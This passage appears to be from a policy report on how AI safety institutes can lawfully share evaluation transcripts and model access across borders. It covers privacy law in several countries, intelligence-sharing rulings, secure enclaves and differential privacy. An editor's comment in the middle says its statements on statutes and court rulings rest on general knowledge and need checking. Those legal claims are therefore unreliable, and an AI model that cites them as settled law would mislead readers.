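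The department can avoid that duty if it reasonably believes that the recipient's law protects the information in a substantially similar way and lets people enforce that protection. Canadian law plausibly passes this test. American law does not for most transcripts, because the Privacy Act of 1974 covers neither files that staff do not retrieve by name nor Australians without permanent residence in the United States.

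Principle 8 also has an exception for disclosures required or authorised by an international information-sharing agreement to which Australia is a party. This arguably includes agreements less formal than a treaty. Even so, the memorandum with Canada would not qualify, because it does not authorise anyone to share personal information. If Australia used the exception under a future agreement, it would still have to satisfy Principle 6.

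### Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information now covers public bodies as well as companies, and the agency that houses the Japanese institute comes under its public-sector rules. Under Article 69, a public body may generally use or provide the personal information it keeps only for its stated purpose, with exceptions that include academic research. Article 71 adds conditions, often including consent, when the body sends information abroad for a different purpose. An institute whose stated purpose included joint testing with foreign partners might therefore avoid those conditions. Anyone relying on a Japanese partner's assurances should read its stated purpose.

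South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act lets a public institution give information to a foreign government for a new purpose where this is necessary to carry out a treaty or other international convention. The memorandum that the Korean and Canadian institutes signed in July 2026 is unlikely to qualify. The Korean institute also may not be able to use this provision, because in 2024 the government removed its parent laboratory from the main list of public institutions, though the laboratory might still qualify as a body created by statute. The Act has separate rules for sending data abroad, which allow transfers with consent or to a destination that the privacy regulator has recognised, among other grounds. Most of the Act does not apply to information collected for national-security analysis.

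In Singapore, the rules for sending a file abroad depend on who holds it. The Personal Data Protection Act excludes public agencies, which follow the Public Sector (Governance) Act and internal government rules instead. The institute is at Nanyang Technological University, which is not a public agency under the Act. The university may send personal data abroad only if the recipient has a legally enforceable duty to protect it to a comparable standard, and a non-binding MoU does not create such a duty. The ministry that announced Singapore's agreements with Britain and the EU does not have to meet that test. If the university gave the ministry a transcript and the ministry sent it to London, the Act's transfer rule would not apply to the second transfer.

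### China

China's nearest counterpart to the other institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and state-backed research bodies. Under Article 36 of the Data Security Law, organisations and individuals in China need official approval before giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law has the same requirement for personal information.

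These articles probably do not apply to a request from the British institute, which cannot prosecute or punish anyone. They are more likely to apply to a request from the AI Office, because the Chinese term for law enforcement usually includes administrative regulators, and the AI Office can impose fines. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, being a regulator makes it easier to receive confidential information. CAISSI has no enforcement powers, but a Chinese official might still treat it as a channel to agencies that do.

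A request not covered by the approval rule is still subject to China's ordinary controls on exporting data. Depending on the amount and sensitivity of the personal data, the sender may need a government security assessment, a standard contract or a certificate. Exporting "important data", which concerns national security and the economy, also requires a security assessment, even if no one can be identified from the data. China exempted many small exports of non-sensitive personal data in 2024, so a few transcripts might need no filing at all. But state bodies must carry out an assessment before sending personal information abroad.

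American and British institutes can avoid some of these problems by testing Chinese models in their own countries. For example, NIST reports that the American institute assessed GLM-5.2, a model whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai released publicly in June 2026. But the institutes learn little from such a test about how Chinese evaluators tested the same model.

The table gives the main provisions that an official in each country would check before sending a transcript abroad.

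| Country | Gateway | Who is protected | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Routine use for records under the Privacy Act; legal authority or the developer's consent for trade secrets | Citizens and permanent residents | Files that staff do not retrieve by a person's name |
| Canada | Section 8, especially consistent use, research and public interest | Anyone, with exclusions for government employees' work details | Publicly available information |
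| Australia | Principle 6, together with Principle 8 | Anyone | A department can send data to a partner that it cannot hold to a non-binding promise |
| Japan | Articles 69 and 71 | Anyone | A broad statement of purpose may avoid the additional conditions for sending data abroad |
| South Korea | Treaty provision for public institutions, together with the rules on overseas transfers | Anyone | Information collected for national-security analysis |
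| Singapore | Enforceable protection abroad for the university; internal rules for ministries | Anyone whose data the university holds | Public agencies are outside the general statute |
| China | Official approval for foreign judicial and law-enforcement bodies; export controls for others | Anyone whose data is handled in China | The approval rule probably does not cover institutes without enforcement powers |

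<!-- Note for the editor: the supplied pages cover only the American institute, its agreements with developers and the pending bills. The statements on statutes, regulations and court rulings in all seven countries, on the status of the Korean and Singaporean host bodies and on the Chinese association rest on general knowledge and need checking against the primary texts. -->

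## Testing whether a partner could supply what home law forbids

A legal gateway for sending a file authorises only the supplier's side of the transfer. The recipient may still receive material that its own law would not have let it collect. Courts in Britain, Canada, Germany and Strasbourg have dealt with this problem in cases about intelligence agencies. None of the cases involved an AI safety institute, so how far the rulings apply depends on how closely an institute resembles an intelligence agency.

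### Six routes around a home rule

Two institutes rarely have the same powers, and one may want a file because only the other could get it. That difference alone does not make the request circumvention, which involves a limit that protects someone, such as a rule requiring a warrant to read people's messages or a rule that a public body may hold only the personal data it needs. British law, for example, gives the British institute no power to make a developer open a model, but it does not forbid the institute to study results that someone else obtained.

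The most direct way for an institute to get around its home law is to ask a partner for the data. Suppose the Canadian institute wants to know what a chatbot's users in Ottawa have been asking about explosives, and Canadian law would require a warrant to obtain their conversations. The institute asks CAISSI, which gets the conversations from the American developer with the developer's consent and sends them on. Nobody in Canada has collected anything and CAISSI has broken no American law, yet the users have lost the protection of the warrant requirement.

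A partner may also send material that nobody requested. CAISSI might attach 300 user conversations to a test report, and an official in Ottawa might save them because they look useful. Keeping them, searching them and showing them to colleagues are still her choices. If a similar attachment arrives every month and nobody objects, the institutes have in effect an unwritten standing request.

A partner with the power to compel developers could also give an institute data that a developer had refused to share with it. The AI Office could not demand files just to help the British institute, but it might open its own investigation and obtain user conversations that the developer had declined to show the British. If the British institute then received a copy, the developer's refusal would no longer protect its secrets or its users. The American AI Security Act, if Congress passed it, would put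 the NSA in a position similar to the AI Office's.

Staff exchanges can pass on information without any file being transferred. Several existing agreements provide for them, and Britain and Canada are exploring them again, according to the Cabinet Office. A British researcher on secondment to CAISSI would read its transcripts under American rules. If she emailed her notes to London, the British institute would have received personal data from abroad in the ordinary way. If she came home and described from memory what one user had written, data-protection law might have little to regulate, because it mainly covers recorded information. Much also depends on whether she is working on CAISSI's projects or looking something up at the British institute's request.

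A model's weights can contain data that home law forbids an institute to collect. For example, a developer might train a model further on its customers' messages. If a partner sent the institute the weights, the institute's researchers could prompt the model until it repeated some of those messages. Testing whether a model leaks its training data is a legitimate part of an institute's work, but this test would leave a collection of private messages on a government server. The researchers could often avoid this by recording how many extraction attempts succeeded and deleting the text.

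Finally, an intelligence agency that would need a warrant to obtain certain messages might get them from a civilian institute that received them in a test file. In Britain, section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets anyone disclose information to an intelligence service for the purposes of its functions, despite any duty of confidence, although data-protection law still applies. The service may then use the information for any of its other functions. GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, could therefore use a name it received in a warning about a cyberattack in an unrelated inquiry.

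### Asking a partner: the British and Canadian cases

The British case, Liberty v GCHQ, followed leaks by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Liberty, Privacy International, Amnesty International and other campaign groups suspected that Britain's intelligence agencies had received their messages from the Americans. The NSA's Prism programme collected communications from internet companies, and its Upstream programme collected them from the networks that carry internet traffic. Even an email between two people in Britain could pass through the United States.

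The government would not confirm most of this, so the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2014), which hears complaints against the intelligence agencies, decided the legal questions on assumed facts. British agencies needed a warrant to intercept communications themselves, but both sides agreed that the interception statute did not apply when the agencies received what the Americans had intercepted.

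The government nevertheless conceded that an agency would act unlawfully if it deliberately avoided the warrant rules by asking a foreign partner to intercept particular communications. It relied on Padfield, a 1968 ruling that a public body must use its discretionary powers to promote the purpose of the statute that created them. An agency could still have a legitimate reason to ask, for example if it lacked the technical means to intercept the communications itself.

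The detailed rules were secret, but after private hearings the agencies agreed to publish a summary. They could ask a foreign government for raw intercepted communications if a British warrant already covered the material and they could not obtain it under that warrant. Without a warrant, they could ask only if they were not deliberately circumventing British law, and the Secretary of State had to decide personally. Either way, the request had to be necessary and proportionate. The agencies said they had never made a request without a warrant. They applied the same internal rules to intercepted material from abroad, whether requested or not, as to material they had intercepted themselves.

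The Tribunal held that the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights applied to receiving such material. It required suitable rules, an adequate public indication of their content, and oversight, but not all the safeguards that apply when a state does the intercepting. By December 2014 the agencies met that standard, partly because of disclosures they made during the case.

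By the same reasoning, the Tribunal ruled in February 2015 that the sharing regime had contravened the Convention until those disclosures, as Brick Court Chambers' *Past intelligence sharing by GCHQ unlawful* (2015) explains. According to Bernal, in *Liberty and others vs. GCHQ and others*, this was the first time in its fifteen years that the Tribunal had upheld a complaint against the intelligence services. Simonsen (2015), in *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal and the rule of law*, nevertheless called it a hollow victory. The agencies could keep receiving material under much the same rules because the public now knew roughly what those rules were.

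The February ruling is more awkward for AI safety institutes because most of their agreements are public only in outline. Two institutes might put excellent rules on personal data in a confidential annex and still fall short if outsiders could not learn their gist.

Padfield also has to be adapted for the British institute, which relies on its department's common-law powers and has no statute of its own whose purpose it could defeat. But courts also prevent ministers from using common-law powers to frustrate an act of Parliament, so the institute would probably still be acting unlawfully if it deliberately evaded a statutory safeguard.

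Parliament has since put part of the rule into legislation. Section 9 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 forbids anyone in Britain from asking a foreign authority to intercept the communications of a person believed to be in the British Islands, unless a suitable British warrant is in place. This applies to officials at the AI Security Institute as well as those at GCHQ, but the institute cannot apply for such a warrant.

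The Canadian case shows how requests to partners can become routine without a court's knowledge. Mosley (2013), the judge who issued the first warrant, gives the history in *Redacted Amended Further Reasons for Order*. In 2007 another judge had refused to authorise surveillance abroad by the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) because the court had no power to authorise it. In January 2009 CSIS asked Mosley for a warrant covering two Canadian citizens who were about to leave the country. It told him that Canadian equipment would intercept their communications from within Canada, and he granted the warrant.

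Mosley issued his full reasons on 4 May 2009. Three days later, Canada's signals-intelligence agency, which was assisting CSIS, asked a foreign partner for the first time to help with surveillance under a warrant of this type. Using the other Five Eyes countries' systems soon became normal practice, but CSIS did not mention this in any later application to the court. An official of the signals agency testified that he and legal counsel had "crafted" his evidence to leave out the partners' role.

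The practice came to light through the annual report of the commissioner who reviewed the signals agency. He had recommended giving the court more evidence about the assistance CSIS might receive. Mosley read the public version in August 2013 and ordered the government's lawyers to appear before him.

They argued that CSIS did not need a warrant to ask for help, because its governing statute gave it a general power to investigate threats and a foreign agency acting in its own country followed its own law. The commissioner had also accepted that the law could allow such requests. But Mosley found nothing to suggest that Parliament had meant the general power to cover foreign agencies intercepting Canadians' communications. He added that the interception might violate the sovereignty of the country where the person was staying, and that only express legislation could authorise such a violation.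 He concluded that the agencies had used his warrants as "protective cover" for activities he had not approved, and that CSIS had breached its duty of candour to the court.

Mosley was also concerned about what a request reveals. The signals agency did not say that the people were CSIS targets, but its partners could work that out. The Five Eyes countries had a long-standing agreement to treat one another's citizens as their own, yet each could depart from it when its national interest required. A partner might act on the information, and a Canadian might be detained or harmed as a result. An institute that asks a partner whether a particular person appears in its transcripts takes a similar risk, because the partner learns from the question that someone is interested in that person.

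The government appealed, but three Federal Court of Appeal judges upheld the finding on candour in July 2014 (*X (Re)*, 2014). The press report *Tories lost July court ruling on CSIS* (2014) says the ruling also strongly supported CSIS's power to operate abroad. Global News' *Appeal court upholds ruling CSIS kept judge in the dark* reported that the government had introduced a bill to let CSIS seek warrants for investigations outside Canada. Parliament passed the bill in 2015, giving judges the authority the court had lacked.

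### Receiving and sending: Strasbourg and Karlsruhe

On 25 May 2021, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Case of Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* that Britain's bulk interception of communications breached the right to private life, partly because no independent body had authorised it. But by twelve votes to five, it found no such breach in the rules for receiving intercepted material from foreign agencies.

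The Court reasoned that domestic law must set out clearly when an agency may ask a foreign state for intercepted material. It must also contain effective guarantees against using such requests to evade domestic law or the Convention. The recipient needs adequate rules for examining, storing, passing on and deleting the material it receives, and an independent body must supervise the system. Because the recipient cannot always tell whether a foreign file comes from interception, these standards cover any material that might. The Court found that Britain's rules, by then set out in a published code, were sufficient.

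The *Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judges Lemmens, Vehabović, Ranzoni and Bošnjak* (2021) disagreed with the majority on this point alone. The four judges thought that a request to a foreign agency needed prior approval from someone independent of the government, as bulk interception did. It is hard to see why a person should lose that protection because a foreign agency did the intercepting. The majority in effect answered that the other safeguards were together sufficient. The judgment also does not settle the position under present British law, because the Court did not examine the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, as the European Audiovisual Observatory points out.

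On the same day the Court decided Centrum för rättvisa v Sweden, which *Big Brother Watch v. UK (Eur. Ct. H.R. Grand Chamber)* (2022) treats as the companion case. Centrum för rättvisa, a Swedish foundation that litigates on human rights, challenged the signals-intelligence agency's power to intercept communications in bulk. Here the Court found three defects that together breached the Convention, one of which was that Swedish law did not require the agency to consider people's privacy before passing material to a foreign partner.

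In the British judgment, the Court also said that a sender must check that the recipient has safeguards that can prevent abuse, including secure storage and limits on further disclosure. These safeguards need not be comparable to the sender's own. This standard is lower than the essential equivalence that the EU requires for transfers of personal data, so an EU institute that properly follows the transfer rules will usually meet it.

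Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had gone further a year earlier, in a case brought by Reporters Without Borders and several journalists. They challenged the law that allowed the Federal Intelligence Service (BND) to monitor foreigners' communications abroad. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020), the court held that the German constitution binds German authorities outside the country and protects foreigners there against such surveillance. According to *Consequences of the German Constitutional Court’s Ruling on Germany’s Foreign Intelligence Service*, this was the first time the court had affirmed that the constitution binds the BND abroad.

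The law failed in its provisions on sharing and cooperation as well as on collection. A note on the ruling from the Bundestag, the German parliament, lists several faults:

- The law did not clearly require the BND to satisfy itself that foreign recipients would handle the data lawfully.
- It did not define those recipients precisely enough.
- When the BND searched its data with terms supplied by a foreign service, the law was as defective as when it used its own.

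The court also required any new rules to stop services from bypassing legal limits by exchanging intelligence with one another. Parliament has since amended the law.

The point about search terms also applies to AI testing. CAISSI might send the British institute a list of email addresses and ask whether any appear in its transcripts. The British staff would run the search on their own server, but CAISSI would have chosen whom to search for. By the German court's reasoning, the staff should check the list as carefully as one they had drawn up themselves.

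### What the rulings have in common, and where they part

All these courts allow public bodies to receive useful information from abroad, but none exempts them from domestic law because the source is foreign. An agency must not use a partner to avoid a domestic safeguard. The European courts also require cooperation rules to be clear enough for outsiders to know roughly when agencies may exchange information.

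They give different reasons, and the difference matters for an institute that circumvents home law unintentionally. The British concession concerned deliberate evasion, so an official who had never thought about the warrant rules might fall outside it, although she could still breach Article 8. Under Mosley's reasoning, a request that no law authorises is unlawful even if the official believed it was proper. An institute with only broad, general powers should take the Canadian warning seriously, because CSIS also relied on a general power.

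The courts also differ over who must approve a request. A minister's decision satisfied the British tribunal and the majority in Strasbourg. Four of the five dissenting judges wanted independent approval, and Mosley suggested that Parliament could let a judge authorise foreign interception case by case. Neither model fits an AI safety institute exactly, since a minister would have little time to review transcripts every week. An institute could let a data-protection officer approve routine files and have someone more senior and more independent approve requests about a named person.

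The rules do not always protect the same people. The German court extended protection to foreigners in other countries. The Canadian case concerned Canadians, and the statutory ban on targeting them was central to it. If two institutes each protected only their own citizens, each could collect data on the other's citizens and then exchange it. The most reliable safeguard is to give everyone whose data is in a file the same protection.

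None of these rulings binds the United States, Japan, South Korea or Singapore. The Strasbourg judgments directly bind only the states in each case, but other Council of Europe members follow the Court's reading of the Convention. The AI Office is subject to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes a similar right to private life.

### How well the comparison fits AI safety institutes

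An institute's ordinary work is finding out what a model can do, which has little in common with intercepting messages. Its staff usually have no interest in a person's name that appears in a transcript. Many institutes depend on developers' consent and cannot compel anyone. The International Network's joint exercises used mostly synthetic data, so they are not an example of institutes obtaining forbidden personal data from one another. The Canadian case documents this practice only among intelligence agencies.

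The courts require stricter rules for more serious intrusions. In Liberty v GCHQ, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal considered Uzun v Germany, an earlier Strasbourg case about police who tracked a man's movements by GPS. The Strasbourg court had accepted less demanding safeguards there than for telephone tapping, because tracking someone in public places interferes less with private life. On that reasoning, a transcript that shows a tester's user name and a few office email addresses needs much weaker safeguards than an interception warrant.

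The comparison is harder to dismiss when the file contains users' conversations. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and these conversations can be as revealing as telephone calls. Logs of an agent's actions can show whom its user writes to and what accounts the user has. An institute may hold such a log only to study the agent, but an intelligence agency could use it to learn about the user.

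Some institutes, CAISSI among them, also work closely with those agencies, and Britain and Canada plan to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting. A file could therefore reach an intelligence agency in a few steps, each of which might look reasonable to the official who took it, though none of this proves that anyone passes on personal data improperly.

The comparison understates the risk in one respect, because the British institute has no founding statute and no specialist overseer like those of the intelligence agencies. The British agencies in the Liberty case worked under statutes that limited the information they could obtain and disclose, and a parliamentary committee, a commissioner and a tribunal could all examine their secret material. Even so, the commissioner remarked that reviewing some of their arrangements for foreign intercepts might be outside his remit. But ordinary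 data-protection law usually applies to the institute more fully than to an intelligence agency, and the institute has no covert powers to abuse.

The intelligence cases are therefore a good guide when an institute asks about identifiable people, receives users' conversations or passes material to a security agency, but they are little help with test questions and average scores. The same institute may need a light check for one file and a strict check for another.

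### A test for the reviewer

Before an institute accepts a file, its lawyer or data-protection officer can ask whether the institute could lawfully have collected the information itself, for the same purpose and with the same safeguards. This test is a synthesis of the rulings, and no court has adopted it for AI safety institutes.

- **Could it have collected this itself?** The reviewer identifies the home law that would have applied if the institute had gathered the file directly. A practical obstacle, such as a lack of Korean-speaking testers, is a good reason to ask for help. If home law requires a warrant or forbids the collection, the institute must comply with it or refuse the file. If the law simply gives the institute no power to compel, the reviewer should find out whether the legislature overlooked the question or deliberately withheld the power.
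- **For this purpose?** The institute may be free to use a name to trace a fault in a model but not to assess whether that person is dangerous. "AI safety" is too broad an answer. The reviewer needs to know what question the file will help to settle and whether a redacted copy would do.
- **With these safeguards?** If the institute would have had to delete its own copy after a month and restrict access to four people, the partner's copy needs the same treatment. This applies whether the institute requested the file or found it in an attachment.

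The table applies the test to some of the harder cases.

| What the partner offers or asks | Likely answer | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|
| A transcript from a test the institute could have run, with a customer's name in it | Yes, but the name may be unnecessary | Ask for a redacted copy |
| User conversations that the developer refused to show the institute | Doubtful, because a refusal to share is not always a legal bar | Take legal advice, and ask first for a summary of the misuse |
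| A secondee's notes about named users | The same as for a file containing those details | Check who instructed her and what she needs to bring home |
| Weights of a model trained on private messages | Depends on whether home law allows the extraction test | Keep the success rate and delete the extracted text |
| A list of email addresses to search for in the institute's transcripts | Probably no, unless the search serves a testing purpose | Refuse, or refer the partner to the formal channel for police requests |

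The reviewer also needs evidence beyond the agency's own assurances. When the British parliamentary committee investigated GCHQ's use of Prism in 2013, it obtained lists of the operations and people concerned, the email addresses and other identifiers on which GCHQ had asked for intelligence, and the warrants in place for each person. It also read the agreements that governed access and a selection of the resulting reports. It concluded that the allegation that GCHQ had circumvented the law was unfounded. An institute could keep a much simpler record, with the text and purpose of each request, the home law that the reviewer checked and the names of later recipients.

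If the institute later wants to pass the file on, the reviewer has to repeat the test with the new recipient in the institute's place. If the British institute was free to collect a transcript for a safety test, but GCHQ would have needed a warrant to obtain the messages in it, GCHQ should get the warrant even though another government body already holds the file.

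## Choosing a form of access

An institute that requests a file can often get the information it needs without receiving the file. For example, its partner could run a test on its behalf or let one of the requesting institute's staff read the file in the partner's office. The table compares six forms of access. The holder is the institute that has the records or the model, and the visitor is the institute that wants information from them.

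| Form of access | What the visitor receives | What the visitor can verify | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published results | Scores and a description of the method | Whether the figures are consistent, and more if it can repeat the test | The holder leaves out an awkward result |
| Redacted transcripts | Edited records | How the agent behaved and how the holder scored it | Someone is still identifiable, or the redaction removes the evidence |
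| The visitor's tests, run by the holder | Scores | Little about how the holder ran the tests | The test questions leak, or the code extracts more than the holder expected |
| Remote queries to a model | The model's replies | How the model responds to tests the visitor chooses | Replies contain personal data, or a login still works after the test |
| Supervised inspection on site | What its inspectors read and note down | The original records and how staff handled them | Inspectors see material the holder had no right to show |
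| Computation in a sealed environment | Agreed outputs | Which program produced the result | Both sides approve a program that releases too much |

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, studied the security side of this choice in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The study, which Google supported, drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. It covers private evaluators who test developers' closed models, but not government regulators, and contains little about personal data. Many of the failures it describes could still happen between two institutes.

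Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read replies. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and perhaps permission to train the model further. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and the developer's internal documents. They also rated how much each kind of access contributes to risks such as theft of the model, and found none free of risk. They rated evaluation data and results among the safest overall, but still "high" for accidental exposure.

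These levels measure how far an evaluator can see into a model, so an institute has to assess the risk to people's privacy separately.

### Published results and redacted transcripts

Access to published results is the easiest to arrange, because the holder has already decided that anyone may see them. These results may be enough for a visitor that only wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack. The Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED) recommends giving enough information for people to understand a result, trust it and use it responsibly.

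For readers to compare results, institutes usually have to publish the method as well as the score. In its account of the institutes' joint test of agents, UK AISI wrote that small changes in method could greatly affect the outcome of earlier exercises. If two institutes publish different scores for the same model, a reader cannot tell from the scores alone whether one of them made a mistake or allowed the agent more attempts.

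A visitor can check a score from redacted transcripts if the redaction leaves the evidence intact. Suppose an agent sent a customer's address to the wrong shopkeeper. If the holder blacks out every name, the transcript no longer shows the mistake. If the holder replaces each name with a consistent label, the transcript can show that the user asked the agent to write to PERSON 2 and that it wrote to PERSON 3, without revealing who anyone is. The holder should use new labels for each transcript, because details linked to one person's label across 50 transcripts could together identify that person.

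The holder could also send only the transcripts that support its score. To prevent this, the visitor can ask for a list of run numbers and pick transcripts from it at random. If the holder scored 5% of a large set of runs wrongly, a random sample of 40 has about an 87% chance of including at least one wrongly scored run. If it scored only 1% wrongly, the chance falls to about 33%, so the visitor would need a larger sample to find rare mistakes.

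### Sending the test to the data

The visitor can send the holder a scoring program and get back only the scores, instead of asking for transcripts. For instance, the British institute might ask CAISI to run the British scoring program on 1,000 stored transcripts. The transcripts stay in the United States, and the British institute learns whether its program's scores agree with those from CAISI's own program.

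CAISSI would have to read the program before running it, to check that it returns something harmless, such as a count of failed tasks, and does not print every email address it finds. Printing them would send the British institute the personal data that this form of access was meant to withhold. The British institute would have to trust CAISSI to run the program unchanged and on all the transcripts.

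If the visitor sends test questions, it also has to consider who will see them, to guard against contamination. The receiving institute has no model of its own to train on them, but if it puts them to a developer's model through the ordinary interface, the developer receives them too.

Remote queries give the visitor more control, since it can choose each prompt after reading the last reply. They are also safer for the holder than handing over a copy of the model. Hurel and colleagues recall that after Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, the full model, including its weights, appeared on a public file-sharing network. A holder that only answers queries keeps the weights and can end access at any time.

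Whoever grants access has to remember to end it. Hurel and colleagues count access that outlasts its authorised period as a separate risk. They recommend logins that expire automatically, a log of each session and rules on how evaluators store a model's replies. If a British researcher is authorised to test a model in Singapore for two weeks, her password should stop working when the two weeks end.

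Monitoring can conflict with the visitor's need for secrecy. Hurel and colleagues suggest that developers review patterns of queries. This helps developers notice attempts to copy the model, but it also shows them what the evaluator is looking for. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy as much as model owners do, because without it their independence and results are hard to trust. Two institutes could agree that the holder will log the time and volume of queries and read the prompts only if it suspects misuse.

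### Inspection on site

None of these methods shows who opened a transcript or whether the holder deleted it on time. To check this, the visitor needs to see the holder's records, most directly by sending inspectors. Inspectors can read the originals at a supervised computer, interview staff and ask to see a file that nobody prepared for the visit. The holder can let them read personal data but not copy it, as some financial-audit regulators already do.

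Inspection is the best form of access for a mutual audit, but it exposes the most, including developers' secrets and other agencies' material. The holder should therefore agree in advance which folders will be inspected and get consent from anyone whose secrets they contain. Inspection also needs a legal gateway, even if no file leaves the building.

Visits are also slow. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) mentions secure physical facilities and tight limits on the questions that outsiders may ask, and argues that routine scrutiny will need simpler procedures and infrastructure that can handle many requests. Two institutes might manage a visit each year and another after a serious incident, but they could hardly arrange one for every disputed score.

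### How a sealed environment works

A sealed environment, usually called a secure enclave, is a protected part of a computer where two parties can combine their data without showing it to each other. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each processor, which uses them to derive a key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check the signatures. The processor encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, so the cloud company that owns the computer cannot read it.

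Before sending anything, each party needs to know what software is running inside the enclave. The chip calculates and signs a hash of the software, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. Each party compares this hash with the one it expects, a check known as attestation. If they match, the parties approve the code, upload their data through encrypted connections and receive the agreed results. The enclave then shuts down.

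Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) illustrate the idea in *Double Blind Evals* with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both check that a program will report only who has more money and will then delete the balances. An AI test is harder to arrange because the code itself may be secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party hide parts of its code, provided that software confirms the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

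### What the pilots tested

The British institute took part in a small pilot in 2024 with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a test that used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret model and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. A researcher wrote the test using invented data, and both organisations reviewed the code before it ran in an enclave on Microsoft's cloud.

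With everyone on a call, preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data and computing the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so people spent nearly all the time agreeing on what to run. The discussion would presumably have taken longer if real secrets had been involved.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a more demanding pilot by Google DeepMind, the Singaporean institute and others. The pilot used a real proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and real secret questions. AVERI, a non-profit auditing institute, tested the model on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, using unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry body that produces benchmarks. Singapore used its own private prompts to see whether the model would produce content harmful in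 a Singaporean context.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an evaluation in which AVERI could not see the weights of Google's model, and Google could not see AVERI's prompts or the model's responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the responses themselves, so the enclave released whole answers to them. Two institutes would not want this if the answers contained personal data, but they could approve a program that released only the scores.

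The technical report gives no test scores, and it acknowledges several weaknesses. Running the model on only open-source code would have taken Google a major engineering effort, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to confirm its fingerprint. Google's own service signed and checked the attestation report, so the company that owned the model and ran the cloud also helped to vouch for the enclave. Two institutes would have a stronger guarantee if they chose a cloud company with no stake in the result.

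Model size is another limit. Brundage and colleagues wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026 that enclaves would need to become significantly more efficient before they were practical for the most advanced models. The later pilot used Flash-Lite, which is well beyond GPT-2 but is still a lightweight model and ran on a single graphics processor. Trask and colleagues expect larger models to need clusters of enclaves, which they have not yet tried. They now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing power.

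Both pilots paired evaluators with a developer and protected prompts and weights. Two institutes comparing records would need far less computing power, since they would run a scoring program rather than a large model, but they would rely on the enclave to protect people's privacy as well as secrets. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that use sensitive data while keeping it decentralised, so the American side may already be gaining some of the necessary experience.

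Attestation also cannot show whether the holder loaded the complete records, because it confirms only which program ran. CAISSI could remove 20 embarrassing transcripts before uploading the rest, and the signature would still be valid. If CAISSI gave its partner a fingerprint of the whole collection when it finished the test, the enclave could later check that nothing had changed since then, but not that the collection was complete when the fingerprint was made.

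The institutes should also decide where the enclave runs. If it runs in the holder's country, the raw records never leave that country. If it runs abroad, uploading them may count as a transfer, even though nobody there can read them. Whoever starts the enclave can switch it off, so an American order could presumably stop a British test on an American company's servers without revealing the test questions.

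### Adding noise to a count

Even a single number can reveal something about a person. Suppose an institute tells a partner that, in 212 of the chatbot conversations it holds, the chatbot encouraged the user to stop taking medication. One user then has her conversation deleted, nothing else changes, and the institute reports 211. Anyone who sees both counts and knows about her request can tell that the chatbot encouraged her to stop taking medication.

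Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the count and limiting how much one person's data can affect what others see. Take two collections that are identical except that one includes her data. For any set of possible published results, S, the method must satisfy:

P(result in S, with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, without her data)

The same must hold with the two collections swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) protects people more. With ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so including her data can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely. If someone thought there was a 50% chance that the collection included her, seeing the published count could raise that estimate to at most 62%.

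A common way to meet this condition is to draw the noise from the Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and makes large errors much rarer than small ones. The scale of the noise is the most one person can change the count, divided by ε. If each person has only one conversation, the scale is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The chance of an error larger than t is e^(−t/scale), which falls to 5% when t is about three times the scale. The error therefore stays within about 6 in 95% of releases, so a true count of 212 would usually appear as between 206 and 218.

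If one person may contribute up to 20 conversations, the scale becomes 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40 and the error about 120. The institute might then publish anything from 92 to 332 for the same true count. A partner comparing two months could not tell whether the behaviour had halved or become 50% more common. An error of 120 would hardly matter in a count of 20,000, but even an error of 6 would make a count of 12 of little use.

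The institute can reduce the noise by counting people instead of conversations. Each person then changes the count by at most one, and the scale returns to 2. But the figure then measures how many users experienced the behaviour rather than how often it happened. The institute could instead include at most two conversations from each person, which would bring the error down to about 12 but leave out part of what the heaviest users experienced.

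Repeated releases weaken the protection because their values of ε add up. Ten releases about the same people at 0.5 each total 5, so her data could make a sequence of results up to 148 times as likely. A partner that asked the same question 100 times, with fresh noise each time, could usually find the exact count by averaging the answers. The institute should therefore give the same noisy answer to a repeated question and limit the total ε in advance.

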